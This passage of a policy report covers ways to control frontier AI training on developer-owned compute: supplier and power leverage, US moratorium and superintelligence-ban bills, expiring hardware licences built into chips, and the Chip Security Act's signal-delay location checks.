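A developer that owns its clusters still depends on other companies and on public authorities, but most of them control only what it can add, and its existing clusters are already large. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per H100-equivalent, the rate used in the earlier examples, half of DeepMind's December 2025 compute could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 37 days. Half of Meta's would take about 58 days, and half of SpaceX's about 94. OpenAI reportedly used slightly less than 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. The runs would take longer if the chips could not work together efficiently, but less time if the developers also used chips they have added since December 2025.

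On the same assumptions, a run ten times as large (10^28 FLOP) would take DeepMind a year, Meta 19 months and SpaceX 31 months without new hardware. An owner whose suppliers cut it off today could still train a model of the current size but would struggle to keep up with the next few generations.

**Chip designers** can withhold only new chips. Nvidia's refusal to sell would hurt SpaceX most. Meta could buy more from AMD, which already supplies about a fifth of its capacity, though AMD might not be able to fill such a large gap quickly. Google would lose part of its supply but could keep expanding with its own TPUs. An installed cluster would shrink as chips failed and the owner ran out of spares, but probably too slowly to stop a run lasting a few months.

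**Chip factories** have more power over Google, because TSMC makes its TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips. If TSMC refused to make chips for a developer that owns its clusters, the developer's growth would slow only after any chips already in production or in stock ran out. Most AI compute is now outside the leading laboratories, so a developer can grow by taking a larger share of the existing supply. Epoch AI expects that the laboratories may use a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the factories produce, and a refusal could have a stronger effect.

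Electricity suppliers can stop a training run on machines a developer has already installed by cutting off the power. But a utility would need legal grounds to disconnect a customer that pays its bills, and a site with backup generators or its own power plant could keep the run going. A developer can also spread one run over several sites, so cutting power to one of them might only slow the run down.

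Some data centres are preparing to use less power on request. In November 2026 OpenAI promised to reduce its sites' consumption when demand on the grid is particularly high, and Nvidia and Google are interested in the same approach. Outsiders could hardly slow a training run this way. If a grid operator asked for a quarter less power for four hours every day, and the developer took the whole reduction out of one 60-day run, the run would finish two or three days late. The developer could avoid even that delay by pausing other work instead.

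Refusing new power connections could do more. Musk told investors in October that power, cooling and buildings limited AI more than chips did. In Ohio, the first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, can largely use existing grid equipment, but OpenAI says further growth will need new power plants and transmission lines. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on transmission lines.

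**Planning authorities** already refuse data centres, though usually for reasons unrelated to AI training. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that US voters approved dozens of ballot measures in November to limit or shrink AI infrastructure projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of US adults opposed AI data centres in their area. The map lists eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects, compared with 96 large sites running or under construction.

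A council can refuse a building permit because of noise, water use or electricity prices, but it normally cannot tell whether the building will train a frontier model or answer search queries. It also decides years before any training would start there, and its refusal has no effect on clusters elsewhere. The developer can build in another county or rent from a company that already has a site. Even large owners sometimes rent, as Meta's contracts with CoreWeave and Google show. If planning authorities blocked enough of Meta's own buildings, Meta would depend more on outside providers, which could then refuse its training runs.

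### Duties for an in-house compute unit

As one remedy, Heim and colleagues propose giving in-house operators the same duties as other compute providers. The part of Google that runs its data centres would then have to keep records of DeepMind's largest jobs, check what DeepMind declared about them, and refuse a run that broke the rules.

Keeping records is the most useful of these duties. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's compute at about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and its range for Meta's laboratory is proportionally as wide, mainly because neither company publishes how it divides its chips between frontier AI and its other products. Epoch AI's range for SpaceX is much narrower. A regulator with access to internal records would learn how much compute each laboratory used and could see a large training run while it was under way. Google and SpaceX already measure and bill outside customers'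 use, so they could probably apply the same systems to their own researchers at little cost.

Checking and refusing would work less well when the developer owns the cluster. A cloud company might want to report a suspicious customer to avoid a fine, but an in-house unit that reported its own laboratory would expose its employer to a fine.

The law could give the in-house unit more independence by making a named manager personally liable for false records, protecting that manager from dismissal, and requiring the records to go directly to the regulator. It could also specify in advance when the unit must stop a run, so that the manager would not have to persuade the chief executive that a model was dangerous. These rules would make an honest refusal easier, but the company would still choose the manager and own the machines.

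Electricity meters could provide a rough outside check on a developer's records. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 and its share of the other computing equipment draw about 1,450 watts at full load, so 100 megawatts could supply roughly 69,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. A developer that reported much less activity than its power use implied would have to explain the difference. The meter would not show whether the chips were training a model or serving users, so an inspector would still need access to the site's network and job records.

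### A moratorium on data centres

A government could also decide directly what an owner may build. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, and a companion bill followed in the House in June. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way.

The bill would apply equally to developers that own their data centres and to companies that rent them out. A site would count as an AI data centre if it were used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It would also count if its power capacity exceeded 20 megawatts and it was designed for liquid cooling or for at least 20 kilowatts per server rack. The definition covers connected sites under common ownership, whether they have one occupant or several. Having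 no customers would not exempt Meta, as it could have under section 22604 of California's SB 1047.

A site just below 20 megawatts could still do some large training runs. By Epoch AI's power estimates, it could power about 9,600 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, not counting cooling. At 40% utilisation, these would need about four months to perform 10^26 FLOP and more than three years to perform 10^27. The limit would therefore cover nearly any new site that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time, along with many that have nothing to do with training.

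The bill would still allow training on machines already in place. Google could start a run of 10^27 FLOP the day after the moratorium began. How much Google could improve its clusters later would depend on the meaning of "upgrading", which the bill also leaves undefined. The definition of a data centre includes server racks, so replacing old racks with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade. Replacing one broken chip with the same model looks more like a repair.

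The moratorium would end only after Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. The laws would have to require federal review and approval of AI products before their release, and let local communities approve or reject new data centres. Other conditions concern jobs, electricity bills and the environment. None of these conditions requires approval for a training run. A developer could therefore train a model and use it internally without releasing it, which would matter if the danger came from the developer's own use of the model or from theft of the weights.

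The bill would let the Energy Secretary issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, all powers that a training inspector would want. But the quarterly public reports would cover matters such as energy, water, noise, wages and financing, with nothing on chips, customers or training runs. Even if Congress added these, quarterly reports would be too slow, because DeepMind could complete the 37-day run in the earlier example between two of them.

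The bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws, to discourage companies from building abroad instead. The ban could slow an owner's growth overseas, but like the domestic moratorium, it would leave installed clusters running.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a more direct measure on 3 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI and a pause in "advanced AI development". The pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for safety and for reviewing models.

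The ban would cover any person or entity, so it would apply to developers whether they owned or rented their chips. A company that broke or tried to evade it would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The summary lists no separate duties for compute owners, such as registering clusters, reporting large jobs or being able to shut them down. It also doesn't specify whether a cloud company that knowingly hosted a forbidden run would break the law.

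*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, defends the bill partly by citing AI companies' own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous. According to the release, Anthropic made a similar promise, and none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up its promise. The argument is especially relevant to Meta, because no compute provider could enforce Meta's promise on machines that Meta owns.

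The ban would be hard to apply before a run began, because it depends on abilities that an inspector can test for only after at least some of the training. It defines superintelligence mainly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary doesn't define "advanced AI development", but the temporary pause would avoid this difficulty if the full bill defined the term by something measurable, such as a FLOP total.

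The new agency would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which presumably includes training. At Google or Meta, it would need its own access to the clusters, because there would be no outside provider to ask for records. The moratorium bill provides for inspections but doesn't control training. The superintelligence ban would control training, but its summary doesn't explain how inspectors would find a run. A workable training licence would have to require owners to apply before starting a run above some threshold, and give inspectors continuous data from the site so they could notice a run started without permission.

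If an owner ignored an order to stop, the agency could prosecute the company and its managers. The threat of prison might well be enough, since a frontier run involves many employees and any of them could report it. Physically shutting down the cluster would be harder. A court could order a utility to disconnect the site, but if the developer had its own power plant, officials might have to enter the site and switch off the machines.

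Neither bill is likely to pass soon in its present form. If they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The November elections made limits on data-centre construction more likely, because the Democrats won both houses after campaigning for them. Such limits would slow the owners' growth, but Google, Meta and SpaceX could continue training on the clusters they already have.

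## Chips that stop working without a current licence

An operating licence built into the chips would bind even Google, Meta and SpaceX, which no cloud company can lock out of the machines they own. The chips would stop or slow down if an outside authority did not renew the licence. Researchers have published several designs since early 2024, but Ansari found in April 2026 that these licensing locks still lacked working prototypes.

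### How a chip gets permission to run

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the exchange between a chip and the authority:

1. The chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero, so it can do no useful work.
2. It generates a new random number and sends it to the authority, usually through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a message that covers the random number and a permitted amount of use. The signed message is the licence.
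4. The chip verifies the signature and checks that the licence matches its random number. It then adds the permitted amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls with every operation the chip performs.
6. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

The authority signs each licence with a private digital key, which it keeps. The chip contains the matching public key, which can only check signatures, so taking the chip apart would not help an owner forge a licence.

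The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie proposes 128-bit numbers and estimates that, even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching any earlier one is about one in 10^25.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a chip can verify its licence offline, and that someone could deliver renewals by hand to a data centre with no internet connection.

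In the basic version, the random number does not reveal which chip produced it or what the chip is computing. This protects the owner's privacy but would also let an owner mix requests from hidden chips with requests from declared ones, so the authority would have to limit how many requests it signed for each owner.

### Why permission has to expire

Chips with an expiring licence need a renewal to keep running, and the owner can't forge one, so blocking messages only makes the chips stop sooner. A simpler lock would let the chips run until the authority sent a "stop" message, but the owner could defeat it by unplugging the network cable. Petrie sees no reliable way to get such a message to chips that are offline, physically shielded or in an unknown place.

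Expiring licences also change who has to act. Under an ordinary law, officials have to step in to stop a run on Google's machines. With these licences, Google would need the authority's signature to continue, and the authority could stop the run by doing nothing. Unfortunately, the run would also stop if the authority was short of staff or lost its own internet connection.

The method fails if the owner can stockpile unused licences. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, suggests that regulators issue new licences only after receiving attested proof that the chips have used the old ones. In the 2025 design, each licence adds to any remaining allowance, so the authority would also have to keep count of the licences it had signed.

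### How long a licence should last

Suppose a developer owns the 100,000 H100s of the earlier examples, which perform 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second. The authority signs a 30-day licence and decides an hour later that the run is too dangerous. The developer can still perform about

4 × 10^19 × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

A one-day licence would leave the developer about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The table gives the FLOP remaining if the authority changes its mind just after signing a licence. If it changes its mind at a random moment, the developer has half as much left on average.

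| Licence length | 100,000 H100s, 16-bit | 100,000 GB200s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^23 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

Before a 30-day licence expired, a developer using GB200s could do about half the computation that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-6 Astra. With a one-day licence, it could do less than 2%. To stop runs of this size partway through, the authority needs licences that last days rather than months.

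Short licences make an outage more harmful. If the authority's servers failed for longer than the licence lasted, every chip that depended on them would stop. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle H100s would waste $4.8 million a day. If the lock also covered chips that serve users, customers of many developers could lose service at once. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

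Even a long licence would not fully protect a data centre during an outage. The allowance returns to zero whenever a chip powers off, so the chip would need a new licence as soon as it restarted. A power cut could therefore stop a whole site, even if its chips had received 30-day licences the day before.

The authority could issue long licences in quiet times and shorter ones when it became worried. But a shorter licence takes effect only after the current one runs out, so this would help only if the authority became worried early enough.

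A lost signing key could do far more damage than an outage. In Petrie's 2025 design, the public key is part of the chip's circuitry, which nobody can change after manufacture. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would use up their allowances and never work again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the private key in several places.

A thief who copied the signing key could sign unlimited licences, and the authority could not cancel the key on chips already sold. Using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage. The authority could also divide signing power among several independent parties, though choosing them would be a political question. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes chips with a built-in maximum that no licence can exceed, which would limit how much a thief could unlock with each licence.

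### Offline licensing

The idea of licensing AI chips came to policymakers' attention through two reports published in January 2024, one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one from the research organisation RAND. Both were mainly about export controls. A smuggled chip that needed regular licence renewals would soon be useless to its new owner.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a security module on every high-performance data centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working if its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, was out of date or if a required licence had expired. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew licences. CNAS noted that companies already sold much of the necessary technology. Apple, for example, uses security hardware to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone.

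The RAND report divided a licensing system into three components, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three. The licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter records the work, and a throttle limits the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, energy, or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work).

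According to Ansari, chips in RAND's scheme would fall to 1% of their normal performance without a current licence. That would hinder a frontier training run nearly as much as shutting the chips off completely, since 100,000 H100s would do the work of 1,000 and need almost eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Ansari compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, through which customers pay to unlock functions on Intel chips.

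In April 2024, Petrie proposed a more detailed design for offline licensing that would need only a firmware update. Each licence is a small file that identifies one chip and contains a serial number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. The chip rejects any licence whose serial number is not higher than that of the last one it used. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about a week of work at an H100's usual speed.

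This version could also cover chips that customers had already bought. Nvidia's public documents imply that the H100 has the main security features it would need. The H100 checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware and prevents owners from going back to older firmware. Owners would still have to install the update, which a government could require by law or make a condition of buying more chips. Petrie thought a fairly reliable version might take six months to develop and deployment could follow within a year. Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing as needing research.

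Existing chips may not have enough secure memory for short licences. The safest place to record used licences is a set of microscopic fuses, each of which can blow only once. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 and blew one for each licence, it could use one licence every 18 days over a five-year working life. In 18 days, 100,000 H100s could perform up to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip could avoid this limit by sending a fresh request for each licence, as in the 2025 design.

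The firmware version also depends heavily on the chip designer. Nvidia would have to write and sign the update, and anyone who stole its signing key could produce firmware without the lock. A flaw in one signed release could help owners evade licensing, and those who wanted to evade it would not install an update that fixed the flaw.

### Embedded off-switches

Petrie's 2025 design would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, because relying on a single lock is a weakness. Each block would have its own random numbers, signature check and allowance, and would do a small piece of the chip's essential work, such as adding numbers or directing data. A block without a licence would stop doing that work, and the chip would produce faulty results.

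An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits around them, and then repeat this on thousands of chips. In most computer security, by contrast, an attacker usually needs only one weakness.

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that a mathematical breakthrough would not defeat them all.

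Petrie's estimate of the number of licences assumes that every block is licensed separately, twice a day. With 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, the authority would sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. That is a lot of work for a system whose failure would stop the chips, although the authority could divide it among many machines.

The requests could also worry developers who keep their data centres offline to protect their models. Each chip would send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per exchange, or 1 gigabyte in total for 100,000 chips, and an outsider could not easily tell whether someone had hidden stolen data in them. At two exchanges a day, copying a 2-terabyte model this way would take almost three years, but someone could send out passwords or short documents in a single exchange.

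Based on experience with bank cards and payment terminals, Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that must also resist physical attacks. The blocks are also spread across the chip with no single protective boundary around them. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a design flaw could stop legitimate work. A faulty block would be particularly hard to repair because it is part of the silicon.

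### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A third design, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, which can record them and block work that breaks its rules. Tampering with the enclosure erases the secret keys inside and can also permanently disable the chip.

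The rules are software, so they can change without new hardware. The processor accepts a change only if enough of the designated parties have signed it. Those parties might be the chip's owner alone or a group of governments. The processor could also require an update every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it.

This update requirement works as a licence, but a slow one. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. To stop a run more quickly, the authority would need to shorten the update interval or include a separate operating licence in the rules. When that licence expired, the processor could switch to a restrictive basic set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size, so that small users could keep working through an outage.

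The researcher David Dalrymple originally had in mind chips that would enforce agreed rules automatically and report nothing to anyone. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the proposal, argued that governments could impose safety rules effectively only if they were sure nobody could break them.

The 2025 report, which Dalrymple co-wrote, is less optimistic, because a chip can't detect a user's intentions and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a processor to check. Petrie and colleagues also think early versions would need occasional physical inspections, because no one should trust new hardware completely. Inspectors would need a register of who owns the chips and where they are, so owners would lose some of the privacy the original idea promised.

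The supervisor handles all of the chip's traffic, so its effect on speed is uncertain, and Ansari found no published answer. In a companion report on the engineering, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases and 5% if regulations required the hardware. One enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who got past it would defeat the whole mechanism.

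### A licence for all use or only for large runs

The simplest rule is that a chip needs a licence for any work at all, so it only has to count clock cycles. Petrie thought this would probably be easier than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, because the chip would not have to detect what kind of work it was doing. Disguising a training run would not help the owner, since every kind of work uses up the licence's allowance.

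But the authority would also gain power over everything else the chips do, from answering users' questions to forecasting the weather. It could try to limit this by renewing the licences of only some of a developer's chips, but the developer could then keep the training run going on the remaining chips and ration its users' access, as Anthropic could if it lost SpaceX's chips.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a regulator or treaty body would give each chip a budget in FLOP, so that large runs needed renewed approval. But the regulator couldn't tell from a single chip's budget whether the chip had taken part in a large run. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips takes 10^21 FLOP from each, which is about 29 days of normal work on an H100. A chip that served users at the same rate for a month would use about as much.

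A licence that applies only to large training runs requires measuring the total computation behind a model, across every chip that contributed. Petrie and colleagues propose signed "receipts" for this. Each guarantee processor counts the operations behind a result, such as a set of corrections to the weights, and attaches the count when it passes the result to another chip. The next processor adds its own operations to the count. The receipts can be traced back to the random numbers that training started from.

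For example, if three groups of chips contributed 3, 4 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a model, its receipt would show 9 × 10^25. The chips could continue without a licence until the total reached 10^26. A developer that moved its saved weights to another site would have to move the receipt too, so the count would not restart. A regulator could also use the processors to confirm that the total was below the threshold without learning the exact figure or anything about the training method.

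Several parts of this are difficult:

- **Double counting.** Chips in a cluster constantly exchange results. If every chip added up all the receipts it received, the same work would appear in the total thousands of times.
- **Computation hidden in data.** A large model can write training text for a smaller one. The regulator has to decide whether the work of writing it counts, and the processors then have to recognise such text.
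- **Weights without receipts.** A model from older chips would arrive with no record. If the count started at zero, a developer could do most of a run on old chips and finish it on new ones. If the chips refused such models, nobody could use them to adapt today's open models.

Cluster size would be easier to measure. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that can exchange data at high speed only within a fixed group, or only with a limited number of other chips, with a limit that a regulator can adjust. A group of 1,000 H100s would be far too slow for a frontier training run, so it could reasonably operate without a licence.

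The limit would become less effective if developers learned to train across many small groups of chips with slow connections between them. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, though these models are still far from the frontier. O'Gara and colleagues expect such methods to weaken limits on cluster size much more than licences, since a chip that needs a licence for all use still needs one when it works alone.

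### What is ready and what is not

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as production systems or functional prototypes, and "near-term" ones could be built without fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table covers the mechanisms that matter most for licences.

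| Part | What already exists | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation and signed firmware | Commercial versions on the H100 | Near-term, but requires R&D to resist determined attackers |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Performance counters meant for debugging | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switches | Published designs | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Published designs | Requires R&D, and speculative politically |
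| Hardware-enforced licences | Similar commercial locks on chip features | Requires R&D |
| Claims checked by a guarantee processor | Published designs and open-source security chips | Requires R&D |
| Limits on connections, built into chips | Concepts | Speculative |
| Signatures from several parties before a run | Concepts | Speculative |

The ratings are Ansari's judgement based on published work, and a chip company may have made more progress in private. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Still, it is fairly clear that chip companies already sell hardware that can check a signature, but that counting the work reliably and stopping the chip against its owner's wishes both need more research.

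The H100's performance counters already track FLOP, memory use and network traffic. Ansari suggests that regulators could use such counters first with cooperative companies, and reserve sealed guarantee processors for agreements between rival states. The counters were not designed to stop an owner from falsifying their readings. The H100's protected computing mode did not yet work across multiple chips, so regulators could not use it to verify an entire frontier training run.

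Some of the smaller components are advancing. The trade publication I-Connect007 reports that Pavona, an open-source platform for security chips, includes cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. A guarantee processor could use something similar. Standards for the hardware are less advanced. Petrie and colleagues found no standards for tamper protection suited to AI chips. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, held a meeting where participants were still identifying priorities for secure hardware in general, according to its *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards*.

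Ansari advises governments to fund the missing research before passing laws that depend on it. If a law today required chips that need a current licence to work, developers would have none to buy.

### Old chips

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. New chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones from frontier training. If the work began at the end of 2026, licensed chips would take over between about September 2030 and late 2034. They wanted the technology ready by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data centre construction, but chips with fully integrated locks will almost certainly miss that date.

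Other versions could arrive sooner. Engineers could replace the card that connects a server to the network with one that acts as a guarantee processor, or attach a separate device to existing machines. They could also use new firmware, or software on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips. These options are somewhat less secure because, for example, an owner could more easily separate an added device from the chip it is meant to control.

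Once new chips required a licence, the share of computing power from chips that work without one would fall quickly. If the total stock doubled every ten months, as Epoch AI researchers found for Nvidia's chips, the old chips would make up an eighth of it after two and a half years. But they would be as fast as ever, so Colossus 2 could still perform 10^27 FLOP in under a month for as long as its chips lasted.

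Better training methods would make that old capacity more useful. Seferis and Fist cited a rate at which compute needs fall by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, 10^27 FLOP in four years would achieve as much as 8 × 10^28 FLOP today. A licence in new chips could hold back the largest future runs, but an owner who kept today's clusters could keep improving its models without permission.

### Chips made elsewhere

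CNAS argued that only a few countries would have to cooperate, because the supply chain for the most advanced chips runs through a small group of US allies. Huawei, however, uses a separate manufacturing chain in China. If American chips needed licences from an American authority, Chinese developers would have another reason to buy Huawei's, and so would buyers in other countries who feared that the US government would shut down their chips.

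A treaty could also cover Chinese chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that any state able to make chips could still leave the treaty gradually by producing new ones without the lock. Ansari expects manufacturing to spread to more countries, and estimates that a few governments will be able to impose such hardware only until sometime between 2032 and 2036. Licensed chips may not become common until the early 2030s, so there may be little time when they are common and a few governments can still impose them.

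A similar problem exists within the United States. Google designs its own TPUs, so it would be building the lock meant to restrain it. An outside authority would need to inspect the design and check that TSMC manufactured the same one. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips. If one chip in 100 had a disabled lock, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Inspectors would destroy those 300 chips, but that is only 0.3% of an order of 100,000.

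### Tampering

An owner physically holds the chips and has years to study them. CNAS warned that commercial security features mostly protect a cloud customer's data from other people and are not usually designed to resist an owner who has the hardware in hand. No one has seriously tried to break any of the published designs on a physical chip.

The lock doesn't have to be perfect, because Petrie aims only to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. That limit is sensible because 10,000 H100s would take 289 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. An expert who could unlock one chip after weeks in a laboratory would still be far from a frontier run. The greater danger is a flaw that someone can easily exploit on every chip, or a hidden change made during design or manufacture.

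Ansari thinks a company trying to evade the rules would mostly look for software weaknesses, which existing security methods could in principle handle. A state could do much more, including physically tampering with individual chips, but would struggle to repeat this thousands of times. Ansari recommends a standard like that of nuclear inspection, which aims to ensure that any tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later.

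That standard might be enough for Google or Meta. Their large data centres are hard to hide, many employees would notice a programme to alter the chips, and a court could punish the company. CNAS also thought evidence of tampering could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

If inspectors can visit, though, they could also examine the training run directly. Petrie and colleagues admit that inspections, whistleblowers and other simpler methods might make their hardware unnecessary where the parties trust each other enough. Licences would help most between visits, because a daily licence would let the authority stop a run within about a day. But if the licence covered all use, the authority would see only requests for more computing time and would need another source to know that the run was happening.

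## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over tracking chips

The Chip Security Act is the closest Congress has come to requiring a control on AI chips after they are sold. The bill would make companies show that advanced chips sold abroad have not gone to China or another embargoed country. Four Republicans and four Democrats, led by Bill Huizenga of Michigan, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

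One of the Democrats, Bill Foster of Illinois, a former particle physicist who has also designed chips, had wanted something stronger. Earlier that month he described a plan under which regulators would track exported chips, and chips without a proper export licence would not start up. The second measure resembled an operating licence. The bill he then co-sponsored kept only the tracking.

### What the bill requires

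Huizenga offered a newer version of the 2025 bill in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The new version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must provide a reliable way to check whether the chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country that Commerce names.

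The requirement covers data-centre AI chips already under US export controls, and computers containing them. It does not cover ordinary processors, network switches or chips for other uses. Chips already abroad would also be exempt until someone moved them to another country or transferred them within the same one, so the requirement would do little about chips already smuggled into China.

Commerce could choose among several kinds of checks and vary them by region and company. Inspectors could audit the chips or count them at the buyer's approved site. A US company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, could periodically attest that it can account for all its chips, provided it keeps continuous control of them, including their repair and disposal. (This attestation is the company's own statement, not one signed by a chip.) A trusted server could signal the chip and estimate its distance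 from the delay in the reply. Commerce could also accept any other method it found convincing.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft would probably prefer attestations for their foreign data centres, because they already control the machines there. A small reseller in Southeast Asia is more likely to face inspections or signals.

The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and demand the information it needs from the companies that design, sell or ship the chip. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

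In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compared the March 2026 version with the original and found that several deadlines had doubled. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, suspected pressure from the chip industry. The June text keeps the March deadlines but loosens the bill further by making it optional to report suspected diversion and by requiring chip security mechanisms only to the extent that they fit Commerce's recommendations to Congress.

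| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text | Latest date if the bill becomes law at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | One year | End of 2027 |
| Companies report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year, if Commerce wants reports | End of 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | End of 2028 |
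| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment | End of 2030 |

Rehman also objected that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which an owner might predict. Nuclear inspectors make some visits unannounced for this reason. Short notice would make cheating much harder, because an owner who had sold chips to a smuggler would have to refill the racks, perhaps with borrowed machines, before the inspector arrived. The word "periodic" does not prevent Commerce from requiring surprise visits, but the bill does not oblige it to.

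### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

Verifying a chip's location by signal delay is simple in principle. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it immediately. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from the chip and not another computer, and measures how long the exchange took.

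Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no farther away than

200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres. Hainan, in the far south of China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip could be in Malaysia or Indonesia but not in China.

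A reply after 30 milliseconds is much less informative. The chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, far enough to be in southern China, or it could be in Singapore on a slow connection. Routers, indirect cable routes and the chip's own processing all add time. Several landmarks in different places can narrow the area, but each still gives only an upper limit on the distance.

This helps against smugglers, who can add delay to make a chip look farther away but cannot make a signal in fibre travel faster. Microwave links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to 300,000 kilometres per second, so a cautious regulator would use that speed instead. The 6-millisecond reply would then mean the chip is at most 900 kilometres away, which still rules out China.

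A smuggler could get around the location calculation by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a computer near the landmark. That computer would answer in the chip's place while the real chip ran in China. Simply disconnecting the chip would be easier. It would then never answer, and Commerce would know that it was missing but not where it was.

### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, rates signal delay above other electronic ways of locating a chip, and above inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to send chips in by post. It judged each method on its accuracy and security, and on whether regulators could repeat it and verify the result. The study recommends a central system of landmarks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases. Relying on inspections alone would cost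 more and become harder to sustain as the number of chips grew.

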